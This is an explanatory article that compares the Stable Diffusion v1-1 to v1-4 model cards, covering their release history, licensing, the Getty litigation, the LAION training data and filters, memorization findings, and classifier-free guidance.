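# The Stable Diffusion v1-1 to v1-4 Model Cards, Compared Version by Version

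## The August 2022 release and how the four cards were written

Stable Diffusion generates images from text descriptions. CompVis, a computer-vision research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, published the first public versions in August 2022 with backing from the British company Stability AI. The group posted four sets of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), named v1-1, v1-2, v1-3 and v1-4, on Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine-learning models. Each set had its own model card, and most of the wording is the same in all four cards.

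A model card is a document that developers publish with a trained model, describing how they trained it, what they intend it for, where it fails and what harm it could do. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file, README.md, which the site displays as the model's front page. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* is a typical example, covering the developers and licence, intended uses and misuses, limitations and bias, training data and procedure, an evaluation and an estimate of carbon emissions. Developers can publish a card without any outside review, so it is best read as their own account.

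### How the model works

Stable Diffusion v1 is a latent diffusion model: it generates pictures in a compressed form, then turns them into pixels. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image of height H and width W, with three colour values per pixel, into a grid of H/8 by W/8 cells with four values each, called the latent. For a 512x512 picture, the latent holds 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, a 48-fold saving, and the decoder can turn it back into a picture with some loss of detail. A separate text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, converts the caption into numbers. The developers used it ready-made and kept it fixed. To generate images, they trained a network called a U-Net to predict noise. During training, the program adds random noise ε to the latent of a real image, and the U-Net receives the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the encoded caption c. The loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t,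 t, c)‖², the squared difference between the added noise and the network's prediction. The caption enters through cross-attention, which lets each position in the grid draw on each part of the text. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, and decodes the result.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training. A training step is one update of those weights, here computed from a batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs. The developers continued training v1-1 to produce v1-2, and they produced both v1-3 and v1-4 from v1-2, so v1-4 is not a continuation of v1-3.

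### From research preview to public release

Much of what is known about the release comes from *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a case in the High Court of Justice in which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reconstructed the events from emails, chat logs and web pages. Stable Diffusion's design came from a paper that Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and others first published on 20 December 2021. The next day, CompVis released code and weights for an earlier latent diffusion model that Stability AI had no part in. Rombach then agreed with Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, that Rombach and another CompVis researcher could use a cluster of Amazon computers to which the company had access. On 26 July 2022, Mostaque told colleagues in a chat that the announcement would come on 5 August. He also said that Rombach and Esser would like to release the model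 under Apache, a licence with very few conditions, but both the date and the licence changed.

The first stage, for researchers only, began on 10 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release "soon", and CDM, a music and art technology site, reported at the time that anyone who wanted the checkpoints had to submit academic credentials. CompVis' *stable-diffusion / LICENSE Commit History* (2022) is consistent with this date, as it shows that an account called valhalla added a licence file to the group's first Hugging Face repository that day. The restriction covered only the weights, and Stability AI claimed that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day.

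That announcement is also the main source for who did what, though it gives little detail. Stability AI named Esser and Rombach as the leaders of the work and identified Rombach as a researcher at LMU Munich. It credited Runway for Esser's part in the project, and Runway and CompVis together for the earlier latent diffusion model on which Stable Diffusion builds. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the index of web images from which the training data came. EleutherAI, a community of open-source AI researchers, gave "support" that the announcement did not specify. Hugging Face hosted the weights. Stability AI supplied the computing power and also credited its developer Katherine Crowson's ideas on conditional diffusion.

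Someone may have leaked the weights before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August and describes users of the forum 4chan making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The entry rests on one TechCrunch article. ActuIA, a French AI news site, also reported an early leak, though it could have relied on the same article. If the date is right, the leaked checkpoint was probably not v1-4. Stability AI later said that researchers had received v1.3, and valhalla uploaded the v1-4 weights to Hugging Face only on 20 August, according to CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4 Commit History* (2022).

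The public release followed on 22 August. CompVis put the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, while Stability AI offered v1-4 through its web service, DreamStudio, for people who did not want to download anything. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a new licence and a safety classifier that was on by default. The company thanked Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams and engineers at CoreWeave, a cloud-computing firm, for help with both, but did not specify who did what.

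In the same post, Stability AI recommended weights it called "v1.4 470k", a few extra training steps on from a "v1.3 440k" model. Neither figure is on the cards. The post's wording suggests that v1-4 continued from v1-3, but according to the cards it resumed from v1-2. Esser gave the same lineage as the cards in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, and as one of the two named developers he was in a better position to know than whoever wrote the company's announcement.

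### The first card and the change of licence

The text of the cards is older than the public release. Rombach first added it to the GitHub repository in a commit (a saved set of changes) titled *stable diffusion*, as a file headed "Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card". The commit predates Esser's revision of the file for the public release and most likely dates from about 10 August, when the code went live. The card listed three checkpoints, v1-1 to v1-3, and gave the licence as "Proprietary".

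Rombach's commit replaced an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell software, with a few lines that reserved all rights to the authors. Recipients could use the weights only for research. They could not distribute harmful or dehumanizing output, or pass on the weights without explicit consent. On the GitHub page, the team described the arrangement as an experiment in safe publication and said they were working on a more permissive licence.

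That licence was the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, dated 22 August 2022. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free, including commercially, provided they respect eleven forbidden uses and impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to. The forbidden uses include harassment, exploiting minors, giving medical advice and predicting crimes for law enforcement. In the text accompanying the new licence, CompVis allowed commercial use but advised against building products on the weights "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations".

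According to its preamble, the licence "is informed by the model card", but their lists of bad uses only partly match. Rombach and Esser's card lists gore, sexual images shown to people who have not consented to see them, and sharing copyrighted material in violation of its terms of use. The licence mentions none of these specifically, though its general ban on unlawful use would cover some cases. The licence also bans medical advice, which the card does not.

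Esser revised the GitHub card in the same commit. He added v1-4, a warning that the model had memorized some duplicated training images, and a blunt sentence advising viewer discretion "irrespective of the input or its intent". He replaced the licence file but left the card's licence line alone, so the GitHub card still had the word "Proprietary", now linking to a licence that was nothing of the kind. The Hugging Face cards took in some of his changes and missed others:

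| | First GitHub card | GitHub card after Esser's commit | Hugging Face v1-1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence line | Proprietary | Proprietary | CreativeML OpenRAIL M |
| Checkpoints listed | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training data, in general | LAION-2B (en) and subsets | LAION-5B and subsets | LAION-2B (en) and subsets |
| Name of v1-2's training data | laion-improved-aesthetics | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ | laion-improved-aesthetics |
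| Warning about memorized duplicates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on viewer discretion | No | Yes | No |

A reader who wants the developers' full warnings about bias therefore has to look at GitHub, while the correct licence is on Hugging Face.

### Two days of edits on Hugging Face

The v1-4 card did not exist when the v1-4 weights were uploaded. Its commit log begins on 22 August, the day of the public release, with 17 commits that day and four the next. The account patrickvonplaten made 13 of the first 17. Two of the other accounts, multimodalart and pcuenq, are labelled in the log as Hugging Face staff. The closing line of the v1-1 card names Rombach and Esser as its writers, which is fair for most of the prose, since Rombach had committed it to GitHub. But neither man's name appears among the accounts that edited the v1-4 card on those two days.

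Somebody had pasted the GitHub card into the early file twice, and the second copy began halfway through a word in the entry on v1-2's training. In the third commit, 72b584c (*Update README.md*), patrickvonplaten deleted the duplicate text, changed the title from "Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card" to "Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card", and raised the number of checkpoints from three to four. The card had only three dots for v1-4's training, so for part of release day it did not explain how the developers had trained the recommended version. The entry was complete by commit 0b2e68a later that day, as CompVis' *Update README.md* shows.

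The detailed pages for these two edits survive in a copy of the repository under another account, bryanhpchiang. The codes identifying both edits also appear in CompVis's own log. Git, the software that keeps the log, computes each code from the content and history of the files, so the match is good evidence that the copy is faithful.

The "Training Procedure" passage originally began "Stable Diffusion v1 is a latent diffusion model", which was true of every version. An edit in 72b584c changed "v1" to "v1-4". All four cards now have the altered sentence, so the cards for v1-1, v1-2 and v1-3 name the wrong checkpoint. The most likely explanation is that someone made the other cards by copying the v1-4 card. The error matters little, because the architecture is the same throughout and the cards list each checkpoint's steps separately underneath.

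The section on misuse had already been copied once before it reached GitHub. According to a note at the top, it was taken from the card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier open image generator, and "applies in the same way to Stable Diffusion v1". The general prohibitions may well apply equally, but the list of misuses did not come from tests on Stable Diffusion and does not distinguish one checkpoint from another.

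The sentence "The model is intended for research purposes only" is a more consequential leftover. It comes from the first GitHub card, where it agreed with the licence. That licence was later replaced, but the sentence remains in all four cards, beside a link to terms that permit commercial use. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the card states an intention and the licence sets conditions, none of which limits use to research. The "research areas" that follow also include artworks, design and creative tools, which stretches the term. A company that read only the card could easily conclude that it may not use the model, while one that read Stability AI's announcement would conclude that it may.

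In a chat on 8 August, which the High Court quoted, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face worried that someone might make horrible images with the open model and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He wrote that if the model were purely academic, one could point to the card, which acknowledged bias and advised against production use. This would be harder if a commercial service had the same name, so he suggested a different name for the academic model. The model and the service both launched as Stable Diffusion.

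### Who trained and released version 1

Each card names Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser under "Developed by". That field does not list Stability AI, which provided the computers, or Runway, which employed Esser. The parties in the Getty case later disputed whether Stability AI was responsible for the release.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that it had used millions of Getty's pictures in training. Getty dropped the training claim before the end of the trial, after finding no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its two main remaining complaints were about trade marks and copyright. Getty complained that the model sometimes produced images bearing its watermarks, in breach of its trade marks. It also alleged "secondary infringement" of copyright, arguing that the model was an infringing copy which Stability AI had brought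 into the country. The copyright claim depended on downloads, and people downloaded version 1 from CompVis's pages. Getty accepted that this claim would fail for v1-1 to v1-4 if Stability AI was not responsible for those pages.

The evidence against Stability AI was mostly the company's own language. Mostaque had written to a potential backer about "our cutting edge open image model" and had told Amazon that the CompVis team was now part of "team stability". The company also admitted in its defence that it "launched" Stable Diffusion. The judge read these as the words of a collaborator. In her view, the links to CompVis's pages in Stability AI's announcements only told people where to find the model. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as copyright owners, and Rombach did not join Stability AI until that autumn. The contrast with version 2.0 also helped the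 company, which released that model from its own pages and under its own name in November 2022.

The judge concluded that CompVis had trained version 1 on Stability AI's computing resources and published it, while Stability AI had funded the development, taken some part in it and publicised the launch. The High Court of Justice therefore held that Stability AI had no direct liability for the release on CompVis's pages, but remained responsible for the versions it had offered through its own API and for v1-4 on DreamStudio.

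This finding partly supports the cards' choice of names, but its scope is narrow. Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis, so the judge did not have to measure how much of the development was the company's. Apart from one witness who confirmed where the files were, she had only documents as evidence, and she called one of the chats "inconclusive" about the extent of the company's direct involvement. Outside court, Stability AI has claimed a larger role. Its *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*, from 2023, describes the model as "co-released" by the company with researchers from LMU Munich and Runway. It credits Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, all by then Stability AI employees, with leading the original release. Blattmann and Lorenz co-authored the original paper, but the cards do not list them as developers, and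 the company's list omits Esser.

Getty's copyright claim failed because the court did not regard the model's weights as an infringing copy, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Getty won only on limited, historic trade mark infringement in images the model had produced. On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the 2026 hearing, at which Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable for copyright infringement. No ruling on the appeal appears to have come out by early December 2026.

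## Versions 1-1 and 1-2: the training images and how they were filtered

All four checkpoints were trained on images from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. The images themselves must be downloaded from the original sites. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes how LAION built the list. The team took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted images that had alt text, the short description a page's author can attach to an image. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and discarded the poor matches, about 90% of the candidates. A language detector identified about 2.3 billion of the remaining captions as English (laion2B-en) and 2.2 billion as other languages. It could not classify the other billion or so, many of which were short texts such as names.

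### The two phases of v1-1

CompVis trained v1-1 for 237,000 steps at 256x256 pixels on laion2B-en, then for 194,000 steps at 512x512 on laion-high-resolution, which contains 170 million LAION-5B examples with images of at least 1024x1024. CompVis doesn't explain in the card why it started at the lower resolution, but it was probably to save compute. A 256x256 image has a latent of 32x32 cells, a quarter as many as a 512x512 image, so the network processes less at each step.

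Multiplying the steps by the batch size of 2,048 gives the number of examples the model saw, counting repeats. The table also includes v1-2, which continued from v1-1:

| Phase | Steps | Examples seen | Size of dataset | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first (256x256) | 237,000 | 485 million | 2.3 billion | 0.2 |
| v1-1, second (512x512) | 194,000 | 397 million | 170 million | 2.3 |
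| v1-2 (512x512) | 515,000 | 1.05 billion | At most 488 million | At least 2.2 |

The first phase was too short to cover all of laion2B-en. If the developers drew examples without repeats, they trained v1-1 on about a fifth of the set. Many of the images were also smaller than the training resolution. Beaumont counted 1,324 million English examples with both sides longer than 256 pixels, so more than 40% of laion2B-en fell short on at least one side. The card does not specify whether the developers enlarged these images or skipped them.

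### Captions in other languages

All four cards summarize the training data as "LAION-2B (en) and subsets thereof". That is wrong for the second phase of v1-1, which used LAION's high-resolution set. In its index of datasets, LAION describes that set simply as the part of LAION-5B with images of 1024 pixels or more, and it describes LAION-5B as multilingual.

Beaumont's counts show that laion-high-resolution can't have been all English. Of the images with both sides longer than 1024 pixels, only 76 million had English captions, and another 57 million had captions in other languages. The remaining 37 million or so would have to come from the images whose captions had no identified language. Beaumont lists 76 million for that group, but this looks like a copying mistake, because all three of the group's size counts are identical to the English ones and one of them is larger than the whole group.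 37 million would be about 3% of the group, close to the share for English. On this estimate, about 45% of laion-high-resolution had English captions.

Hugging Face's *laion hd subset*, a partial download of the set, is consistent with that. Its language column has 91 values, and about half of the first few dozen rows are labeled English. Others have captions in German, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Portuguese. The labels are sometimes wrong (one Spanish film title is labeled Lithuanian), but the captions clearly show that the set is multilingual.

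The cards' list of training phases correctly gives LAION-5B as the source, so a careful reader could spot the problem. The same mistake appears in the section on bias, which describes the training data as subsets of laion2B-en. By the estimate above, roughly a tenth of the captions used over the whole of v1-2's training were ones that LAION had not classed as English. The cards' warning that the model works worse in other languages could still be right, since that small share is divided among many languages.

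### The three filters for v1-2

The developers trained v1-2 for its 515,000 steps on a set they called laion-improved-aesthetics. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card*, this set contained the laion2B-en images with an original size of at least 512x512, an estimated aesthetic score above 5.0, and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.

Beaumont counted 488 million English examples above 512 pixels on both sides, so the size condition alone removed nearly four-fifths of laion2B-en. The cards do not give the size of the filtered set, but it cannot have been much larger than 488 million and was probably much smaller.

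The aesthetic score predicts, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like an image. According to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), LAION trained the first version of the predictor on 5,000 rated images from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI-generated pictures. It trained the second on 176,000 ratings from the same collection, which had since grown, along with 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site. Rombach's first card linked to Schuhmann's code for an "improved" predictor, which was most likely this second version.

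The predictor scores an image using only its CLIP embedding, a list of numbers e that summarizes the image's content. It computes a weighted sum, score = w·e + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings. LAION also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the linear model because the team preferred the look of the images it ranked highest.

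So the score reflects the tastes of particular groups of raters, adjusted by the taste of the LAION team. It is also slightly circular, because the AI-generated pictures included some from Stable Diffusion. The aesthetic threshold of 5 still admitted about 600 million of the 2.37 billion English examples, roughly a quarter. Only 12 million reached 6, so about 98% of the images that passed the aesthetic threshold scored between 5 and 6.

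LAION trained its watermark detector on 90,000 images, about half of them watermarked. The team found most of the watermarked ones by searching an earlier dataset for phrases like "cat watermark". They tried to build a test set, but people disagreed about whether some things, such as small transparent text at the bottom of a photo, counted as watermarks. In the end they chose a model by their own judgment, and Beaumont called it "good" at spotting the obvious marks of stock-photo sites. No error rate has been published for the cards' cut-off of 0.5.

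The watermark filter also came after v1-1, and the cards list none for either phase of that version's training. Beaumont reported that 6.1% of laion2B-en had a watermark probability above 0.8, which would mean about 30 million such examples in the first phase. The partial download of laion-high-resolution, used in the second phase, includes a photograph with a Getty Images copyright notice and a watermark probability of 0.78. Since v1-2 started from v1-1's weights, it could have kept some of what v1-1 had learned about watermarks. This is one possible reason why later versions sometimes produced them. Another is that the detector missed some watermarked images.

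In its launch announcement, Stability AI called LAION-Aesthetics the "core dataset" and said that a new model had selected the images by how "beautiful" they were, building on ratings from Stable Diffusion's alpha testers. This fairly describes just over half the examples that v1-2 had seen, but none of v1-1's training. Stability AI didn't mention laion2B-en as a starting point, the high-resolution set, or the filters for size and watermarks. The testers' ratings were the only ones it mentioned, although the second predictor was trained on more contest photographs than AI-generated pictures.

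### A sample of 12 million images

Few people could inspect data on this scale. In late August 2022, the blogger Andy Baio asked the software developer Simon Willison to help make some of it searchable. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, described how they loaded 12,096,835 entries with an aesthetic score of 6 or higher into a public database. Nearly half of the images came from just 100 web domains. These five had the most:

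| Domain | Images |
|---|---|
| i.pinimg.com (Pinterest) | 1,043,949 |
| render.fineartamerica.com | 601,106 |
| us.123rf.com | 497,244 |
| cdn.shopify.com | 241,632 |
| photos.smugmug.com | 225,582 |

Together they supplied about 22% of the sample. The domain shows where an image was stored, which is often not where it came from. Pinterest's users, for example, mostly collect other people's pictures. The sample also included images from 123RF, a stock-photo agency. Such agencies put watermarks on their preview images, which is why a watermark filter was needed.

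In *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images...* (2022), Baio wrote that the 12 million images were about 2% of the 600 million used to train the last three checkpoints and 0.5% of the 2.3 billion used at first. Both totals are too high. The 600 million includes every English example with a score of at least 5, even those too small for v1-2, and v1-1 was trained on at most about 485 million of the 2.3 billion.

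The sample is also far from random, because it covers only the top 2% of the images that passed the aesthetic threshold. It probably has too many art prints and too few ordinary snapshots and product photos. Schuhmann described the subset as selected by score alone. If so, it would also include images that v1-2's other filters removed. One address that Willison quoted, from an Idaho potato site, ends in "w310", which suggests an image only 310 pixels wide. The sample is good evidence of the kinds of sites LAION drew on, but if an image is missing from it, that is very weak evidence that the model never saw the image.

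### Duplicates and memorization

All four Hugging Face cards have the warning about memorized duplicates that Rombach's first GitHub version lacked. The warning begins "No additional measures were used to deduplicate the dataset", and the developers had seen "some degree of memorization" as a result.

The word "additional" is accurate because LAION had already removed repeated web addresses. But the same picture at two addresses would still count as two examples. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023), a later study, reports roughly 700 million duplicated images in the English set, or about 30%, with a precision of 91%, meaning that about 9% of the flagged images were not duplicates.

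Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce its training images. Other researchers usually cite the study under the name of Nicholas Carlini, one of its lead authors. The team attacked v1-4, which inherited v1-2's weights, in four steps:

1. They compared CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates in the training data, and selected the 350,000 most duplicated examples.
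2. They used each example's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from different random noise, 175 million in total.
3. They looked for prompts where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so close agreement suggests that the model is reproducing something it has memorized. To avoid matches based only on a plain background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared the least similar pair.
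4. They checked the candidates against the real training images. For two images a and b with d values each, the distance was √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d), and they counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy.

This gave 94 copies. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most promising candidates by eye and found 13 more, for a total of 107, or about one in 3,300 examples they tried. (The preprint's total of 109 is an addition error.) Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

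These results support the cards' warning but do not give an overall rate of memorization. The team searched where copying was most likely and used known captions, which would make the rate look higher than in ordinary use. But they also used a faster, cruder way of generating pictures and a strict definition of copying, so they may have missed some cases. When they tried 10,000 unusual images instead of heavily duplicated ones, they extracted none. The same method extracted 3 of 500 unusual images from Imagen, a Google model.

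It is also unclear when the memorization happened. Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million images. If that is how many passed the filters for v1-2, then training v1-2 alone used each entry six or seven times on average, and an image with 100 copies would have appeared more than 600 times. Much of the memorization could plausibly have started during that training, but only testing each checkpoint could show whether it did.

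Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have since cited this research. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) writes that this worries him because he wrote the papers about privacy and security.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) announced the same day that it was taking its datasets down temporarily.

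None of v1-2's three filters was meant to catch such material. LAION had also published a score estimating the probability that an image was "unsafe", which could have helped, but the cards do not mention using it for any checkpoint. In its later review, LAION (2024) found that the overwhelming majority of the matches it identified had an unsafe score above 0.99, so even a very lenient cut-off would have removed most of them. Stanford's list matched 788 entries in laion2B-en, but it is impossible to tell from these counts which images the developers downloaded or which checkpoints were trained on them.

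The Stanford report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, but CompVis kept v1-1 online. The model's page has shown 69,003 downloads in one month.

LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had worked with child-protection organizations to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. Many of the links were probably dead already. The new dataset has about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, and the stricter one also leaves out most other sexual content. Hugging Face has blocked at least one re-upload of the old dataset and directs visitors to the new one (*Access to this dataset has been disabled*).

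In June 2026, the link to laion2B-en led to the stricter replacement, which LAION provides only to users who log in and agree to share their contact details. The replacement has about 2.1 billion rows instead of 2.3 billion, so it is not the data v1-1 trained on. It is unclear whether the laion-high-resolution link still opens, and LAION's collection of stricter replacements has no high-resolution set. For laion-improved-aesthetics, Rombach's card linked only to the code for the aesthetic predictor, not to a dataset.

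## Versions 1-3 and 1-4: caption dropout and two continuations of version 1-2

CompVis trained two more checkpoints, each starting from v1-2. For both, it withheld the caption from a random 10% of the training examples, a technique called text-conditioning dropout. CompVis's *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists 195,000 further steps on laion-improved-aesthetics, the filtered dataset used for v1-2. The *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, in a copy of CompVis's card on Hugging Face under the account kcplummer, lists 225,000 steps on a dataset called "laion-aesthetics v2 5+".

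| | v1-3 | v1-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | v1-2 | v1-2 |
| Further steps | 195,000 | 225,000 |
| Examples in those steps | 399 million | 461 million |
| Expected examples without a caption | 40 million | 46 million |
| Total steps, including v1-1 and v1-2 | 1,141,000 | 1,171,000 |
| Name of the dataset | laion-improved-aesthetics | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |

Versions 1-3 and 1-4 share most of their training. About 81% of v1-4's steps took place before v1-2 was finished, so any difference between the two must come from the last fifth of training.

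### How classifier-free guidance works

The only reason the cards give for the dropout is to improve classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the generated image. An older method, classifier guidance, needed a second network, trained separately to classify noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) removed the need for this classifier by training a single network to predict noise both with and without a label, then combining its two predictions.

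Caption dropout takes one line of code in training. For each example, the program replaces the caption with an empty one with a fixed probability, then adds noise and updates the weights as usual. The cards do not specify what CompVis replaced the dropped captions with, but it was probably an empty string, since its sampling script uses an empty prompt.

To generate an image, the program runs the network twice at every step on the same noisy latent, once with the prompt and once without. It then computes:

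prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

Here s is the guidance scale. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form, as does the help text for CompVis's script, mirrored from GitHub on the Chinese code-hosting site GitLink. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At s = 7.5, guidance multiplies the difference the prompt makes by 7.5, so the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far outside the range between the two predictions.

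At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the model makes its ordinary prediction with the prompt, and higher scales strengthen the prompt's effect. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses this method, applying the same random dropping and the same scale to a different kind of diffusion model.

Ho and Salimans wrote the formula differently, as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional. The two forms are equivalent when s = 1 + w, so the 7.5 in CompVis's examples corresponds to w = 6.5 in the paper.

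The idea behind the formula comes from Bayes' rule. A model that estimates how likely an image z is in general, p(z), and how likely it is given a caption c, p(z|c), also contains an implicit classifier, because p(c|z) is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z). If both predictions were exact, guidance would push each step towards images with a high value of p(z) × p(c|z)^s, which are images whose caption would be easy to guess. Real networks' predictions are not exact, and Ho and Salimans pointed out that the combined prediction need not match any actual classifier, so their case for the method rests on experiments.

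Guidance roughly doubles the computation, because the network runs twice per step, and it makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike. Strongly guided samples in the paper also had saturated colours.

### Why 10%

Ho and Salimans tested dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 50% on 64x64-pixel images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They trained each model for 400,000 steps, generated 50,000 images at each guidance strength, and scored the results by FID and Inception score. FID measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier confidently recognizes the individual images and the images cover many classes.

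The 10% and 20% models performed about equally well, while the 50% model was consistently worse. Seeing this requires reading the two scores together, because stronger guidance raises the Inception score but, beyond a small amount, makes FID worse. For example, the 10% model reached an Inception score of 131.1 at w = 0.6, with an FID of 7.19. The 50% model needed w = 1.0 to reach the same Inception score, and its FID was 9.13. The researchers concluded that a network needs to devote only a small part of its capacity to working without labels.

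CompVis's 10% is one of the two rates that did well, and the cards link to the paper, so the developers may have taken the rate from there. But the evidence applies only loosely to Stable Diffusion. The ImageNet models used class labels instead of sentences, and they had dropout from the start of training, whereas CompVis introduced it after 946,000 steps. Ho and Salimans also tested nothing above w = 4, or s = 5, which is well below 7.5. They did not test a model without any dropout, the comparison that would matter most for v1-1 and v1-2.

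### A guidance scale of 7.5 without dropout

The cards mention no dropout for v1-1 or v1-2. Yet the v1-1 card from CompVis sets the guidance scale to 7.5 in two of its three image-generation code examples, and the GitHub script uses 7.5 by default for every v1 checkpoint.

This is not necessarily a mistake, because the text encoder can turn an empty prompt into numbers like any other, and a network that has never trained on one will still return a prediction. That prediction may be poor, however. At s = 7.5, the formula equals 7.5 × conditional − 6.5 × unconditional, so any error in the unconditional prediction is multiplied by 6.5. If the network in the earlier example had predicted 0.3 without the prompt instead of 0.2, the result would have been 1.8 instead of 2.45. Dropout trains the network to make this unconditional prediction.

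The cards' wording fits this reading, since they describe dropout as a way to "improve" guidance, not as a requirement for it. The developers also evaluated the early checkpoints with guidance, so it must have worked to some degree. Versions 1-1 and 1-2 may have been trained with some unrecorded dropout, but nothing in the cards suggests it.

The guidance scale of 7.5 was most likely copied, since the code examples on the v1-1 and v1-3 cards are nearly identical and 7.5 was already the script's default. The v1-1 card gives no evidence that 7.5 suits that checkpoint best, so the value is only a starting point for someone using v1-1. The copy of the v1-4 card no longer sets a scale in its examples, so the software's default applies.

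### Conflicting accounts of v1-4

CompVis described v1-4 inconsistently across several pages. On its Hugging Face organisation page, CompVis wrote that each version was "created from the checkpoint of the previous version". That would make v1-4 a continuation of v1-3, but the table directly below lists v1-4 as v1-2 plus 225,000 steps.

The overview card lists v1-4 twice, first with 195,000 steps on laion-improved-aesthetics and then with 225,000 steps on laion-aesthetics v2 5+. A copy on AlphaNeural, a site that republishes model cards, has the same two entries.

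| CompVis page | v1-4 starts from | Steps for v1-4 | Data for v1-4 | Data for v1-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-3 and v1-4 cards | v1-2 | 225,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| Organisation page, introduction | v1-3 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Organisation page, table | v1-2 | 225,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| Overview card, first entry | v1-2 | 195,000 | laion-improved-aesthetics | laion-improved-aesthetics |
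| Overview card, second entry | v1-2 | 225,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| GitHub page | v1-2 | 225,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |

The first v1-4 entry on the overview card is almost certainly an error. It matches the v1-3 entry above it word for word except for the version number, so somebody probably copied that line and forgot to delete the copy. It also conflicts with the card's introduction, according to which higher versions were trained for longer, because it lists 195,000 steps for v1-4, the same number as for v1-3.

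The organisation page's introduction is harder to dismiss, because the dataset names allow a reading in which both it and the detailed entries are true. It still looks like a loose summary, since every detailed entry lists v1-2 as the starting point for v1-4.

### One dataset or two

The Hugging Face cards use the name laion-aesthetics v2 5+ only for the v1-4 data, while the GitHub page uses it for the v1-2, v1-3 and v1-4 data. The GitHub definition, as it appears in GitLink's mirror, lists the same size, aesthetic and watermark filters that the cards give for laion-improved-aesthetics. It calls the scoring model "LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2", while the cards call it only "an improved aesthetics estimator".

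The two names most likely refer to one dataset. When Esser added v1-4 to the GitHub card, he switched to the newer name throughout. The Hugging Face cards seem to combine the old entries for v1-2 and v1-3 with a new entry for v1-4, which makes the new name look like a new dataset.

CompVis may instead have trained v1-4 on LAION's full set of about 600 million images with a score of at least 5. In that case, v1-4's training data included many small or watermarked images that v1-3's did not, and its 461 million examples would not have covered the set even once. If CompVis used the filtered set and it had 160 million images (the figure that Nasr and colleagues used), v1-4 went through it almost three more times, which would have given the model more chances to memorize duplicates. The GitHub definition makes the filtered set more likely, but the v1-4 card does not define the set.

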